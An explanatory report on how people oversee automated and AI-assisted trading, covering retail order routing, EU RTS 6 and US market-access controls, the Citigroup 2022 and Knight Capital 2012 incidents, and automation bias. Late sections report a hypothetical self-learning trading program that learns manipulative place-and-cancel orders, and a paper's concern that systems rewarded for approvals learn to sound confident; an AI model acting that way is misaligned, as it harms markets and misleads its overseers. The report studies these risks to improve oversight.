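# Human oversight of automated trading and the difficulty ordinary customers face in challenging it

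## Where do people fit into automated trading, and what does it mean to challenge it?

Automated trading uses software to make some of the decisions a broker or trader would otherwise make when buying and selling shares, options and other securities. Trading counts as algorithmic if software determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or size. In guidance from February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, called professional trading without algorithms an exception. RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reproduces the guidance.

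Retail customers, people who invest their own money through a broker or app and are not professionals, deal with the same kind of software but don't run it. It checks their orders and chooses who fills them, and in some accounts it buys and sells without new instructions from them. Human oversight is anything people do to supervise the software, including approving its actions, watching it run, reviewing its results and switching it off. A challenge comes from a customer who thinks the software got something wrong. How well either works depends on where people are involved in the process, and following a single order shows most of those points.

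### One order, from the tap to the confirmation

An order placed in a trading app goes to the broker, which decides where to send it next. Many investors assume that the app connects them straight to the market, according to *How Online Stock Trading Works* (2024), a guide from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

Suppose a customer taps "buy" for 25 shares of XYZ, the fictional company in FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025). The broker first checks whether the order complies with the law and the broker's own policies. Software usually does this check, so the first automated decision is whether the order goes ahead.

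The second is where the order goes. The broker may fill it itself or send it to an exchange, to an alternative trading system (a venue that matches buyers and sellers without being an exchange) or to a wholesaler (a dealer that often sells shares out of its own inventory). A customer can sometimes ask for a particular venue, which an older guide from the SEC, the US securities regulator, mentions doing by phone, possibly for a fee, but hardly anyone does. Charles Schwab's *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) shows that customers left the choice to the broker on 99.93% of orders in S&P 500 stocks in April 2026. At Robinhood the figure for June was 100%.

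Robinhood's algorithm sends each order to the market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell) most likely to give a good result based on past performance, according to the company's *Stock, ETF, and options order routing*. Robinhood Securities' *Held NMS Stocks and Options Order Routing Public Report* (2026) shows that five firms received about 95% of Robinhood's orders in S&P 500 stocks in June 2026, with Virtu taking 33.86% and Citadel Securities 20.80%. G1 Execution Services received 21.66% of the market orders, which buy at whatever price is available, but only 0.58% of the marketable limit orders, which set a price cap that current quotes already meet. So a customer who picks one of these order types over the other is also unknowingly changing which firm is likely to be on the other side of the trade.

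The market makers pay Robinhood 12.35% of the spread, the gap between the best public bid and the best public offer, on orders filled in regular hours. If the best bid for XYZ were $9.99 and the best offer $10.01, Robinhood would receive about a quarter of a cent per share, or six cents on the whole order. SEC examiners have noted a possible trade-off between such payments and the price a customer gets. Robinhood Securities says the payments do not interfere with its search for the best execution. All the market makers pay the same rate, which removes a reason to favour one of them over another, but Robinhood still has a reason to favour market makers that pay over venues that don't.

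The wholesaler makes the third decision. Its systems determine whether to fill the order from inventory or pass it on, and at what price. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by an industry standards body for wholesale markets, describes how such a system can work. Models forecast prices and estimate trading costs. Pricing algorithms use the forecasts to adjust the quotes clients see, and a separate layer of automatic limits checks each trade before it goes out. The review's example is a currency dealer, so it shows the type of system involved, not what Virtu or Citadel Securities runs. Firms that use AI in trading mostly use it in small modules, such as the forecasting models, which feed older software that does the trading.

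The customer then gets a confirmation. FINRA's sample lists the number of shares, the price of $10, the total of $250 and the day the shares will arrive. It does not name the firm that filled the order or explain why that firm was chosen. A Schwab executive said in Kiplinger's *How a Stock Trade Actually Works* in 2021 that a trade took 0.08 seconds on average from submission to validation. At that speed nobody at the broker or the wholesaler can have looked at the order, so the only human decision about it was the customer's choice to buy 25 shares.

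### What else software decides for retail customers

Routing is the most frequent automated decision in a retail account and probably the least visible. Five other automated decisions matter at least as much to the people they affect.

| Decision | What the software settles | What the customer did beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order routing | Which exchange or firm receives the order | Tapped "buy" or "sell" |
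| Portfolio rebalancing | What to sell and buy, and when, to bring a portfolio back to its target mix | Accepted a target mix, perhaps years ago |
| Automatic liquidation | Which holdings to sell, and when, because they no longer cover the customer's loan | Borrowed from the broker and agreed to its terms |
| Trade cancellation | Whether a completed trade looks like an error and should not stand (a person may make the final ruling) | Traded, and may already have acted on the result |
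| Prompts to trade | Which customers get which alert, and when | Left notifications on |
| Orders from AI trading agents | How to turn an instruction into actual orders | Gave the instruction, and may or may not approve each order |

The last column matters for any later dispute. A customer unhappy with how her order was filled can at least point to that order, but if the broker's software sold her holdings overnight, she placed no order and the broker can point to an agreement she signed.

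The legal label "algorithmic trading" covers only some of this list. ESMA (2026) issued its guidance partly because national regulators had come to supervise algorithms differently, and much of the text is about what counts as one. The definition covers software that decides when to rebalance a portfolio. It also covers a "smart" router, which sets other features of an order as well as the venue, but not a simple router that chooses only the venue. A tool that merely informs a trader of an opportunity is excluded, provided no algorithm then handles the execution. By the same reasoning, an app's prompts to trade would seem to be excluded too, even if an alert moves thousands of customers to buy the same share in the same minute. The EU's rules on trading algorithms exist to keep markets orderly, so the definition depends on what software does to orders. That doesn't always match the customer's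 concern, which is what the software does to her money.

### In, on and over the loop

People who design or regulate automated trading systems describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle in which software takes in information and acts on it.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. At some trading firms, an algorithm prepares orders and a trader authorises them, singly or several at a time, before they go to the market. The main drawback is delay, since prices move while the trader reads. In the text RegAlert reproduces, ESMA says that a trader's sign-off does not take a firm outside the rules on algorithmic trading, because software had already set the price or the quantity that the trader approved.

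With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. This is the usual arrangement in wholesale markets, where FMSB found that human traders still supervise trading systems that use AI. One of its hypothetical cases involves market-making software that learns from its own results and changes its quotes and order sizes with little human input. Such a program could wrongly treat a price movement caused by its own trades as a market signal, and trade faster in response. The main drawback of this arrangement is that a trader watching the screen can stop the program only after the first bad orders have gone out.

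When a human is over the loop, they set goals and limits and review results in aggregate, without watching each action. Retail order routing works this way. US brokers must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for a customer's order, and a broker that does not review each order must conduct "regular and rigorous" reviews of how well orders were filled. FINRA's *Customer Order Handling* recommends committees that meet at least quarterly and can change the routing.

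Averages hide individual failures. If, for example, a router saved customers one cent a share on 99% of orders and lost them ten cents a share on the other 1%, the committee would see an average saving of 0.89 cents a share and might reasonably be pleased. Breaking the results down by type of order would help if the failures cluster in one type, but FINRA reports finding firms that had not done this adequately. It also found firms whose routing logic was not based on execution quality.

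Other bodies divide the same range differently. In May 2026, the International Organisation of Securities Commissions, which brings together the world's securities regulators, issued a toolkit for supervising AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets*, 2026). It has four levels, from "human-in-control" to "human-out-of-the-loop", according to *What IOSCO's new AI Supervisory Toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a guide by the software vendor ipushpull. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes five roles, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who monitors outcomes while the AI acts continuously within agreed limits. Its "approver" is a human in the loop, while its "observer" could be on the loop or over it, depending on how closely the person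 watches.

These labels apply to individual decisions, not to a whole firm or even a whole order. The customer buying XYZ was in the loop for the decision to buy. Nobody was in the loop for the routing decision, though a committee oversaw it. At the wholesaler, a trader may have been on the loop, watching this trade among thousands of others. A broker that advertises "human oversight" could mean any of these.

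### Explaining, contesting, auditing and stopping

Holding an automated system to account can mean four different things, which people often conflate. Explaining an automated decision means telling a person what data or reasons were behind it. Contesting a decision means disputing that particular decision before someone who can change it or compensate for it. Auditing a system means having someone who does not operate it systematically check its records or behaviour. Stopping a system prevents its next action but does not reverse the trades it has already made.

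The XYZ customer has the first of these, at least in a general form. If she trades through Robinhood, she can read a clear enough description of how an algorithm chose her market maker based on past performance. Suppose she suspects that she overpaid. Her confirmation shows a price of $10.00, a cent below the public offer of $10.01, so she seems to have done well. To contest the fill, she would have to show that another firm would have sold to her at, say, $9.99, but the explanation contains nothing about her order or the prices other firms would have given. She can ask for a routing report on her own orders, which FINRA expects brokers to get right, but even an accurate record of where her order went wouldn't show what would have happened elsewhere.

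The customer is even less able to audit the router. The broker's committee has execution data for all the broker's customers, and FINRA can examine the broker, but she has neither the data nor the authority. She can close her account, but the router will keep handling other customers' orders. Her own trade was over in a fraction of a second, too quickly for her to stop it.

A client may also be able to contest a price that the dealer cannot explain. In another of FMSB's hypothetical cases, a dealer's AI model reads notes on a client's past business and recommends a worse price for that client. The client is an institution with a relationship manager, so it can contest the price, but the dealer may be unable to work out why the model made the change. An auditor could still compare the prices that similar clients received without knowing how the model arrived at them. FMSB expects explanations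 of complex models to run into practical limits and would put more weight on monitoring what the models produce. That is sensible advice for a firm managing its own risk, but it is less useful to a client who wants to know the reason for one price.

### Who can supervise, and who can object

Two problems follow from these arrangements, one on each side of the screen.

The first is that supervisors may be unable to do their job well. FMSB wants every AI model used in trading to have a named human owner and holds that responsibility for a bad decision cannot lie with the model alone. Its members are market participants who are broadly confident in their existing controls, yet even FMSB accepts that a trader may start relying on a model's summaries without applying proper judgment. Mills adds that responsibility gets harder to trace as systems act more on their own, especially when models change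 over time and come from outside suppliers. Naming an owner establishes who answers for a failure, but it doesn't ensure that the owner could have foreseen the failure or stopped it in time.

The second problem is that the people who bear the losses usually lack the knowledge and records to object. Mills concluded that consumers will need to be able to "oversee, understand and challenge" decisions made with AI. AI trading agents, which place orders on a customer's behalf, could make that even harder, since FINRA lists poor auditability among the risks of AI agents. Ordinary order routing already falls well short of what Mills described. FINRA advises customers to review every confirmation and to contact the firm at once about any transaction they don't understand or didn't authorise. That advice helps when the customer never placed the trade. But the XYZ customer did authorise hers, and 25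 shares at $10 is easy to understand, so she has no reason to call even if the router handled her order badly.

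## How do firms' own staff check and stop trading algorithms?

Unlike the customer who bought 25 shares of XYZ, staff at firms that run trading algorithms can inspect the software and stop it, and regulators require them to do so. In the EU, a firm must test an algorithm before release, set automatic limits on its orders, monitor it while it trades and be able to cancel all outstanding orders. The firm must also review all of this once a year.

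The detailed EU rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, or RTS 6. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises national regulators on applying them, but it is not binding. It follows a 2024 review of firms' automatic order checks, which regulators carried out because of a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The review found that most firms had the checks but ran them in different ways and not always well.

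### Testing before release

Before a firm releases an algorithm, it must check that the algorithm works with the exchange's systems, run it through different scenarios and test how it handles heavy traffic. For the heavy-traffic test, ESMA wants reasonable assurance that the firm's systems could process twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. A person designated by senior management must then authorise the release, and trading limits must already be in place. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) summarises this requirement in its *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision against Citigroup.

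The firm must test again after any material change. ESMA's examples include new decision rules, a new data supplier, a retrained machine-learning component and a change to the risk limits. Small adjustments are harder to deal with, because a firm may not test any of them even though together they can make the algorithm behave quite differently.

Changes to a firm's controls can also go wrong. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a parallel decision by the Bank of England's supervisor of banks, describes a case at Citigroup. In January 2021, staff asked for some checks to be removed from the bank's order router because another system already performed them. A software bug then also switched off the router's checks on duplicate orders, price and volume.

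In May, a single client order began to generate about 600 orders a second. The exchange spotted the problem at 14:27, and by 14:45 a Citigroup IT team had obtained the trading desk's approval and cancelled the client's order. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders, about half an hour of output at that rate, so the fault had probably been running for more than ten minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's own monitors missed it because the bug had disabled some of the firm's checks, including the one that would have alerted them.

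The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time and did not follow an order through all of them. Testing the whole route might have exposed the gap.

### Limits on every order

RTS 6 requires each order from a running algorithm to pass five kinds of pre-trade controls before it reaches the market. A price collar stops orders priced too far from the market. The other four cap the value of an order, the number of shares in it, the number of messages the firm sends and the number of times a strategy can repeat itself. A firm can't rely solely on the exchange's limits.

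Large orders need extra care because software usually splits them into smaller "child" orders before sending them out. A limit of 10,000 shares per order won't stop a mistaken order for a million shares if the algorithm has already split it into 1,000 pieces. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original "parent" order as well as the child orders, and to keep a running total in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop.

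Setting each limit at the right level matters as much as having one, because a limit that is too loose never stops anything and one that is too tight interrupts legitimate trades until people stop taking it seriously. ESMA wants trading, risk and compliance staff to set the levels together, using data, and to count how often each limit triggers.

Limits on trading algorithms fail as a check if traders can change them on their own. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a limit on the size of automated quotes about 985 times without the approval that the bank's policy required. They didn't know they needed approval. Thirty-one of the changes raised the limit.

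These controls would do little to help the XYZ customer. They are meant to keep erroneous orders from disrupting the market or bankrupting the firm, and an order for 25 shares at $10 would pass all of them even if the router had sent it to the wrong place.

### Soft blocks and hard blocks

A soft block warns the trader that an order looks unusual and lets the trader send it anyway. A hard block stops the order. ESMA says firms must have hard blocks and strongly recommends soft ones, set at lower thresholds so that the warning comes first.

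Traders can't lift a hard block on their own, even with a third party's consent. Someone must first thoroughly review the limit behind it, and risk and compliance staff must take part in any change. ESMA doesn't consider a block hard if the trading desk can override it or a trader can get around it by splitting the order. The firm may still choose to send an order that has breached a control, but it needs a written procedure for doing so.

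A soft block warns the trader, who can override it. ESMA recommends that overriding one take some effort, such as retyping the order details. It also wants the staff who monitor trading to see these warnings, especially when one trader sets off several.

### Watching, stopping and reviewing

RTS 6 requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function to watch live trading. The risk function must not answer to the trader and must have the authority to challenge them. By that standard, neither the head of the trading desk nor an IT department qualifies, because the first is too close to the trader and the second has too little power. Depending on the alert, staff may stop the algorithm from trading one share, withdraw it from one market or shut it down.

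Monitoring depends heavily on how the software presents its alerts. In May 2018, a client wanted Citigroup to buy and sell 3,516,027 shares in the same company at the closing price, to move the client's position from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. Citigroup's monitoring tool didn't show that the two orders belonged together or rank alerts by size, so staff worked through the alerts in sequence. They resubmitted part of the purchase before the closing auction ended and found the rejected sale only afterwards. With no matching sale, buying two million shares pushed up the closing price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

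If monitoring reveals a serious fault, staff can use the kill function, which cancels all unexecuted orders at once. The FCA notes that compliance staff must have contact with the people who can operate it. Staff have a reason to hesitate before using the kill function, because it cancels good orders along with bad ones.

Many firms buy their algorithms, or the software that runs them, from outside suppliers, but ESMA still holds the firms fully responsible. A firm's contract with its supplier must give it access to test records and data, and the firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without asking the supplier. It also cannot simply accept the supplier's choice of limits.

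The last check is an annual self-assessment, which goes through RTS 6 article by article. The risk management function leads it and senior management approves it. Reviews like this can find a problem that the firm then doesn't fix in time. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders in Europe had good reason to override soft blocks. They warned that erroneous orders might get through and disrupt the market. One of the systems they named was PTE, which a trader used 21 months later to enter a $444 billion basket of shares by mistake.

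### How the US and UK rules compare

The main US rule is the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010 as Rule 15c3-5. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or alternative trading system, or that give customers such access. It covers all orders sent through that access, including those entered by hand. In the EU, the pre-trade controls in RTS 6 are mandatory only for algorithmic trading and for clients who trade directly through a firm's systems, although ESMA expects firms to have some protection against errors in other orders too.

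The US rule requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, fall outside reasonable bounds on price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, with a narrow exception that lets another broker perform some regulatory checks. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

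RTS 6 regulates the algorithm itself in more detail than the US rule does. It requires tests before release and a kill function, while the text of the US rule does not specifically require either. The US rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, which leaves more to the broker's judgment and to later enforcement. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, whose software had sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market in 2012.

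The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 after leaving the EU. In August 2025, the FCA published a review of how firms that trade with their own money were complying with it, but made no new rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Most firms understood their obligations, though *FCA*, a note on the review by the law firm CMS, reports significant variation in how well they met them.

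It is unconfirmed whether the UK amended its version of RTS 6 in 2026. CMS's *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives* lists robust trading controls and a consultation on market outages among the FCA's priorities for the year, but neither amounts to a change in RTS 6.

### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's trade. The tool the trader might have used to assemble the basket of shares wasn't working, so the trader entered the order directly into PTE.

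PTE had one field for the dollar value of a basket and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader did check the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, and the software used a price of -1 instead of showing an error. The field therefore read -58,000,000, which looked like the right number for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

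At 08:56 a pop-up showed 711 warnings, the first 18 of them visible without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 came from hard blocks and the rest from soft blocks. The trader's options were "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose to override without reading the whole list. The hard blocks removed 58 of the orders. A second box then showed the total for the remaining sale, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm it.

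The FCA traced what happened to the basket after that:

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the execution system because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
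| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was meant to spread the sale over the rest of the day, so only a small part of it reached the exchanges in the first few minutes. That part, $1.4 billion, was still about 24 times the total the trader had intended to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

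The people responsible for live monitoring didn't stop it. The desk that normally watched these orders was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, eight minutes before the pop-up. The execution system sent the covering desk 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and the desk escalated none of them. Its staff were calling other trading desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31 and followed up four hours later.

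By then the trader had found the error. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly, and saw a large and growing short position in European shares. It took several attempts to cancel the orders, which stopped at 09:10:30, just under 14 minutes after they had started trading.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. The FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The second fine also covered weaknesses in the bank's controls going back to April 2018.

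### Why the warnings failed

The FCA rightly criticised Citigroup for letting the trader dismiss hundreds of warnings without seeing them. But forcing the trader to scroll through another 39 screens would have been a poor remedy, because hardly anyone would read 711 messages carefully before placing a trade. The trader needed to know that the basket was worth $444 billion.

PTE had a soft block for the value of a whole basket, set at $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because market data was missing, showed only that the value could not be found. The missing data had therefore weakened both the field the trader checked and the warning that should have caught the mistake. Leaving the field blank, or not continuing without a price, would have been safer than showing a plausible number.

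A $58 million basket spread over 349 stocks averages about $166,000 per stock, far below PTE's soft limit of $50 million for a single order, so the number of warnings was a sign that something was wrong. But the pop-up mixed all kinds of warnings together and showed 18 lines at a time, so this alert looked much like a routine one.

Traders may also have grown used to dismissing the warning. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk clicked through a PTE pop-up and missed a real fault caused by a software update. The trader said the pop-up often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. A warning that often appears for harmless reasons is easy to ignore, though the penalty notices don't establish that habit explains what happened in 2022.

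A clearer warning might not have been enough either. The final confirmation box showed the correct total for the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader still clicked "OK". ESMA's suggestion of making traders re-enter the details could help, depending on which details they re-enter. A trader who retyped 58 million into the quantity field would have repeated the mistake. Asking for the dollar value in a separate box and comparing it with the software's own figure would have exposed the mismatch.

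The surest protection was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and the London desk got the same limit 11 days after the error. The FCA concluded that it would have prevented the incident. But $4 billion is almost 70 times the amount the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error could get through. Hard blocks must allow the largest legitimate trades, so catching ordinary mistakes still depends on warnings that people will read.

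### When the algorithm contains AI

The same controls apply when an AI model helps decide what to trade. In wholesale markets, these controls sit outside the AI component, as in the currency dealer's system that FMSB described. A cap on order size works the same way whether the order came from a simple formula or a neural network, so a firm can limit its losses without fully understanding the model.

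For a similar reason, FMSB prefers monitoring a model's outputs to explaining its internal workings. It may be impossible to say which data led a model to predict that a price would rise, but anyone can check later whether the price rose. At a minimum, FMSB wants firms to confirm that a model gives the same output under the same conditions.

This approach has limits, some of which FMSB acknowledges. In its hypothetical example, a self-learning market-making program might learn that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps it trade on the other side of the market. That could be market manipulation, even though each order might pass every limit on price and size. Firms would need further controls that detect patterns across many orders. The protection would also weaken if firms put AI inside the control layer, which FMSB says they don't currently do in wholesale markets.

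FMSB's review draws on discussions with its own members, many of whom run the kind of systems it describes. These members have an interest in its conclusion that there is no clear need for separate rules on AI. The conclusion may still be right, but the review offers hypothetical case studies rather than data on how often the controls work.

ESMA asks for more explanation than FMSB thinks will always be practical. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It also expects firms to take account of AI-generated trading signals when they set their limits. RTS 6 itself doesn't mention AI, and the EU's AI Act doesn't currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk.

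The two positions are partly compatible, because compliance staff can understand broadly what a model does without tracing every prediction. They conflict if a model is so complex that the firm can only judge it by its results.

Firms that rely on results also need staff available to look at them. Citigroup's software produced plenty of evidence that something had gone wrong on 2 May 2022, but the team that should have been watching was understaffed, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year.

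## Can people supervise systems that act faster than they can?

Citigroup's trader needed almost 14 minutes to stop a mistaken sale, even though the algorithm was spreading the orders over the whole day. On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a large US broker, took 45 minutes to stop a much faster fault, in which a router sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million.

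The case is strong evidence that people can't supervise fast trading by stepping in once it goes wrong. But several of the mistakes behind it happened when staff had plenty of time.

### The morning of 1 August 2012

The fault lay in a router called SMARS, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. SMARS received customers' parent orders and sent child orders to the market to fill them. In July 2012 Knight was updating SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August.

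The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if every server had the new code, because a server with the old code would run Power Peg when the flag was on.

Power Peg had also become more dangerous since Knight last used it. Originally, a counter tracked the shares already traded and stopped the function from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After the move, the function would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

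Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

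When trading began, the seven updated servers worked correctly, but the eighth started running Power Peg. That server repeatedly sent child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded this, but the information never reached SMARS.

When the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. The account collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their main monitoring tool didn't display the account's limit or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

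The technology team then looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

By the end, SMARS had turned 212 small retail orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other investors got better prices and some got worse ones. A customer of a different broker could have overpaid that morning because Knight, a firm she may never have heard of, had missed a server.

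### What each minute cost

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. SMARS was completing almost 1,500 trades a second. The loss didn't build up evenly, since it depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares, but the averages give a rough idea of how much a delay cost.

| Time until someone stops the router | Trades completed | Average loss |
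| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 1,500 | $170,000 |
| 10 seconds | 15,000 | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $10 million |
| 14 minutes (about as long as Citigroup's trader took in 2022) | 1.2 million | $143 million |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $460 million |

A person who steps in has to notice the problem, diagnose it and act. Knight's staff noticed the problem quickly. Most of the delay came while they tried to diagnose it, and a wrong diagnosis made the problem worse.

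Knight's technology staff didn't need to know what was wrong with its router, SMARS, to disconnect it. The SEC concluded that Knight should have given them clear guidance on when to cut off a malfunctioning system. If they had been required to disconnect SMARS after two minutes of unexplained trading, Knight would have lost about $20 million at the average rate. Disconnecting it would also have interrupted customers' legitimate orders, a serious drawback for a router that handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but would still have done far less damage than leaving it on.

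An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner. The account where the unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. The positions reached $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million per second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit within the first second, before anyone could have read an alert.

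### The case for automatic limits

*Illusion of Control*, a paper from a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses this mismatch to argue generally against relying on a human in the loop in fast markets. People have limited attention and react slowly, so their attempts to intervene during high-frequency trading fail, even though firms and regulators assume that a person's involvement keeps an automated system accountable. The paper supports its argument with research on human cognition and two cases, Knight and the 2010 Flash Crash, when US share prices suddenly plunged and then largely recovered.

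Its alternative is to build safeguards into the trading system. Circuit breakers would halt activity automatically, and firms would approve constraints on a model before using it. AI agents would monitor themselves and pass only ambiguous cases to people.

The Knight case supports the first two proposals, because a working limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped most of the damage. It is weaker evidence that people should have a smaller role overall, because Knight's staff had almost an hour and a half to read the emails before the market opened, and several days to check the servers. The SEC held that a simple written requirement to double-check the installation could have prevented the whole incident. That check would also have been a form of human oversight, carried out when speed didn't matter.

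Self-monitoring is the weakest part of the proposal. A system can pass on an ambiguous case only if it can detect the ambiguity. SMARS lacked the one fact that would have revealed the fault, which was that the orders were already complete, and Citigroup's order-entry software treated a missing price as an ordinary number. A separate program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it would not have needed to detect ambiguity, but Knight didn't have one.

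Automatic stops can also do harm. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of a forum it runs with firms and academics described a kill switch that shuts down a faulty system but also blocks payments across the financial system. They also discussed whether AI agents might act too quickly for existing kill switches and circuit breakers, which suggests that a stop button for people to press won't be enough. For the riskiest uses, some favoured circuit breakers that firms set in advance.

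It isn't clear how much of this is new. Some members asked whether AI posed any risk that ordinary algorithmic trading didn't. Others answered that AI systems are less predictable and operate on a larger scale. If they are right, firms will find it harder to list in advance everything a limit should catch. That is a reason to limit totals, such as money at risk, rather than particular kinds of mistake.

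### Does the argument apply to slower decisions?

Many automated decisions in finance leave plenty of time for a person to review them. A committee that reviews a broker's order routing every quarter has weeks to study the results, and when a portfolio has drifted from its target mix, the trades to correct it can usually wait an hour for someone to approve them.

Effective oversight requires more than time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork with AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, gives four requirements: overseers need to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and intervene in time. Slowing a decision down helps directly with the last requirement but does little for someone who doesn't understand the system or can't see what it did.

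Even an overseer who has all four may accept the machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. This tendency is called automation bias, and it doesn't depend on the machine being fast.

A field experiment on screening early-stage innovations, a task far from trading, suggests how AI recommendations affect the people reviewing them. The 228 participants made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 innovations to reject. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons. Participants with the AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject an innovation.

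Both groups with AI also did better than the people working without it, so siding with the AI was often the right choice. This makes the 19% hard to interpret as a measure of automation bias, because a reviewer who usually agrees with a good system may be careless or may be correct. To tell the difference, researchers need to include recommendations they know are wrong and count how many the reviewers accept. A trading firm has the same difficulty when it judges its staff by how often they approve the software's suggestions.

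### Automation bias and loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI makes people worse at supervising it. Their position paper reviews earlier research and reports no new experiments.

People who see an AI's answer before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it, an effect known as anchoring. People who must approve one action after another stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research on experienced software developers who supervise AI coding agents. These developers came to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and to assume that code was correct if it passed its tests.

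The other part builds up over months or years. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. A trader who has let a model set prices for several years will have little recent practice at judging a price when the model breaks down. The plan in *Illusion of Control* to send people only the ambiguous cases could make this worse, since they would get the hardest decisions without the routine ones that used to keep them in practice.

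Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight may affect the AI itself. If a developer trains the system to treat approvals as success, a tired reviewer who approves anything that sounds confident will teach the system to sound confident. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and give no evidence that it has happened in trading.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, because following a plan that an agent is carrying out is harder than judging a document someone has found. Adaptation can also make oversight worse. A trader who has seen a thousand sound recommendations has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and so to read it less carefully.

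The evidence for long-term loss of skill is weaker than the evidence for automation bias. Some of it is developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and some comes from tasks such as essay writing. None of it measures how fast traders lose their skills.

Too little work can be as bad for an overseer as too much. Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* describes people worn down by constant checking and people whose vigilance fades because nothing happens, and notes that both can happen to the same person on the same day. Fewer alerts would have helped the Citigroup trader who faced 711 warnings, but someone who watches a quiet screen for weeks may need more to do.

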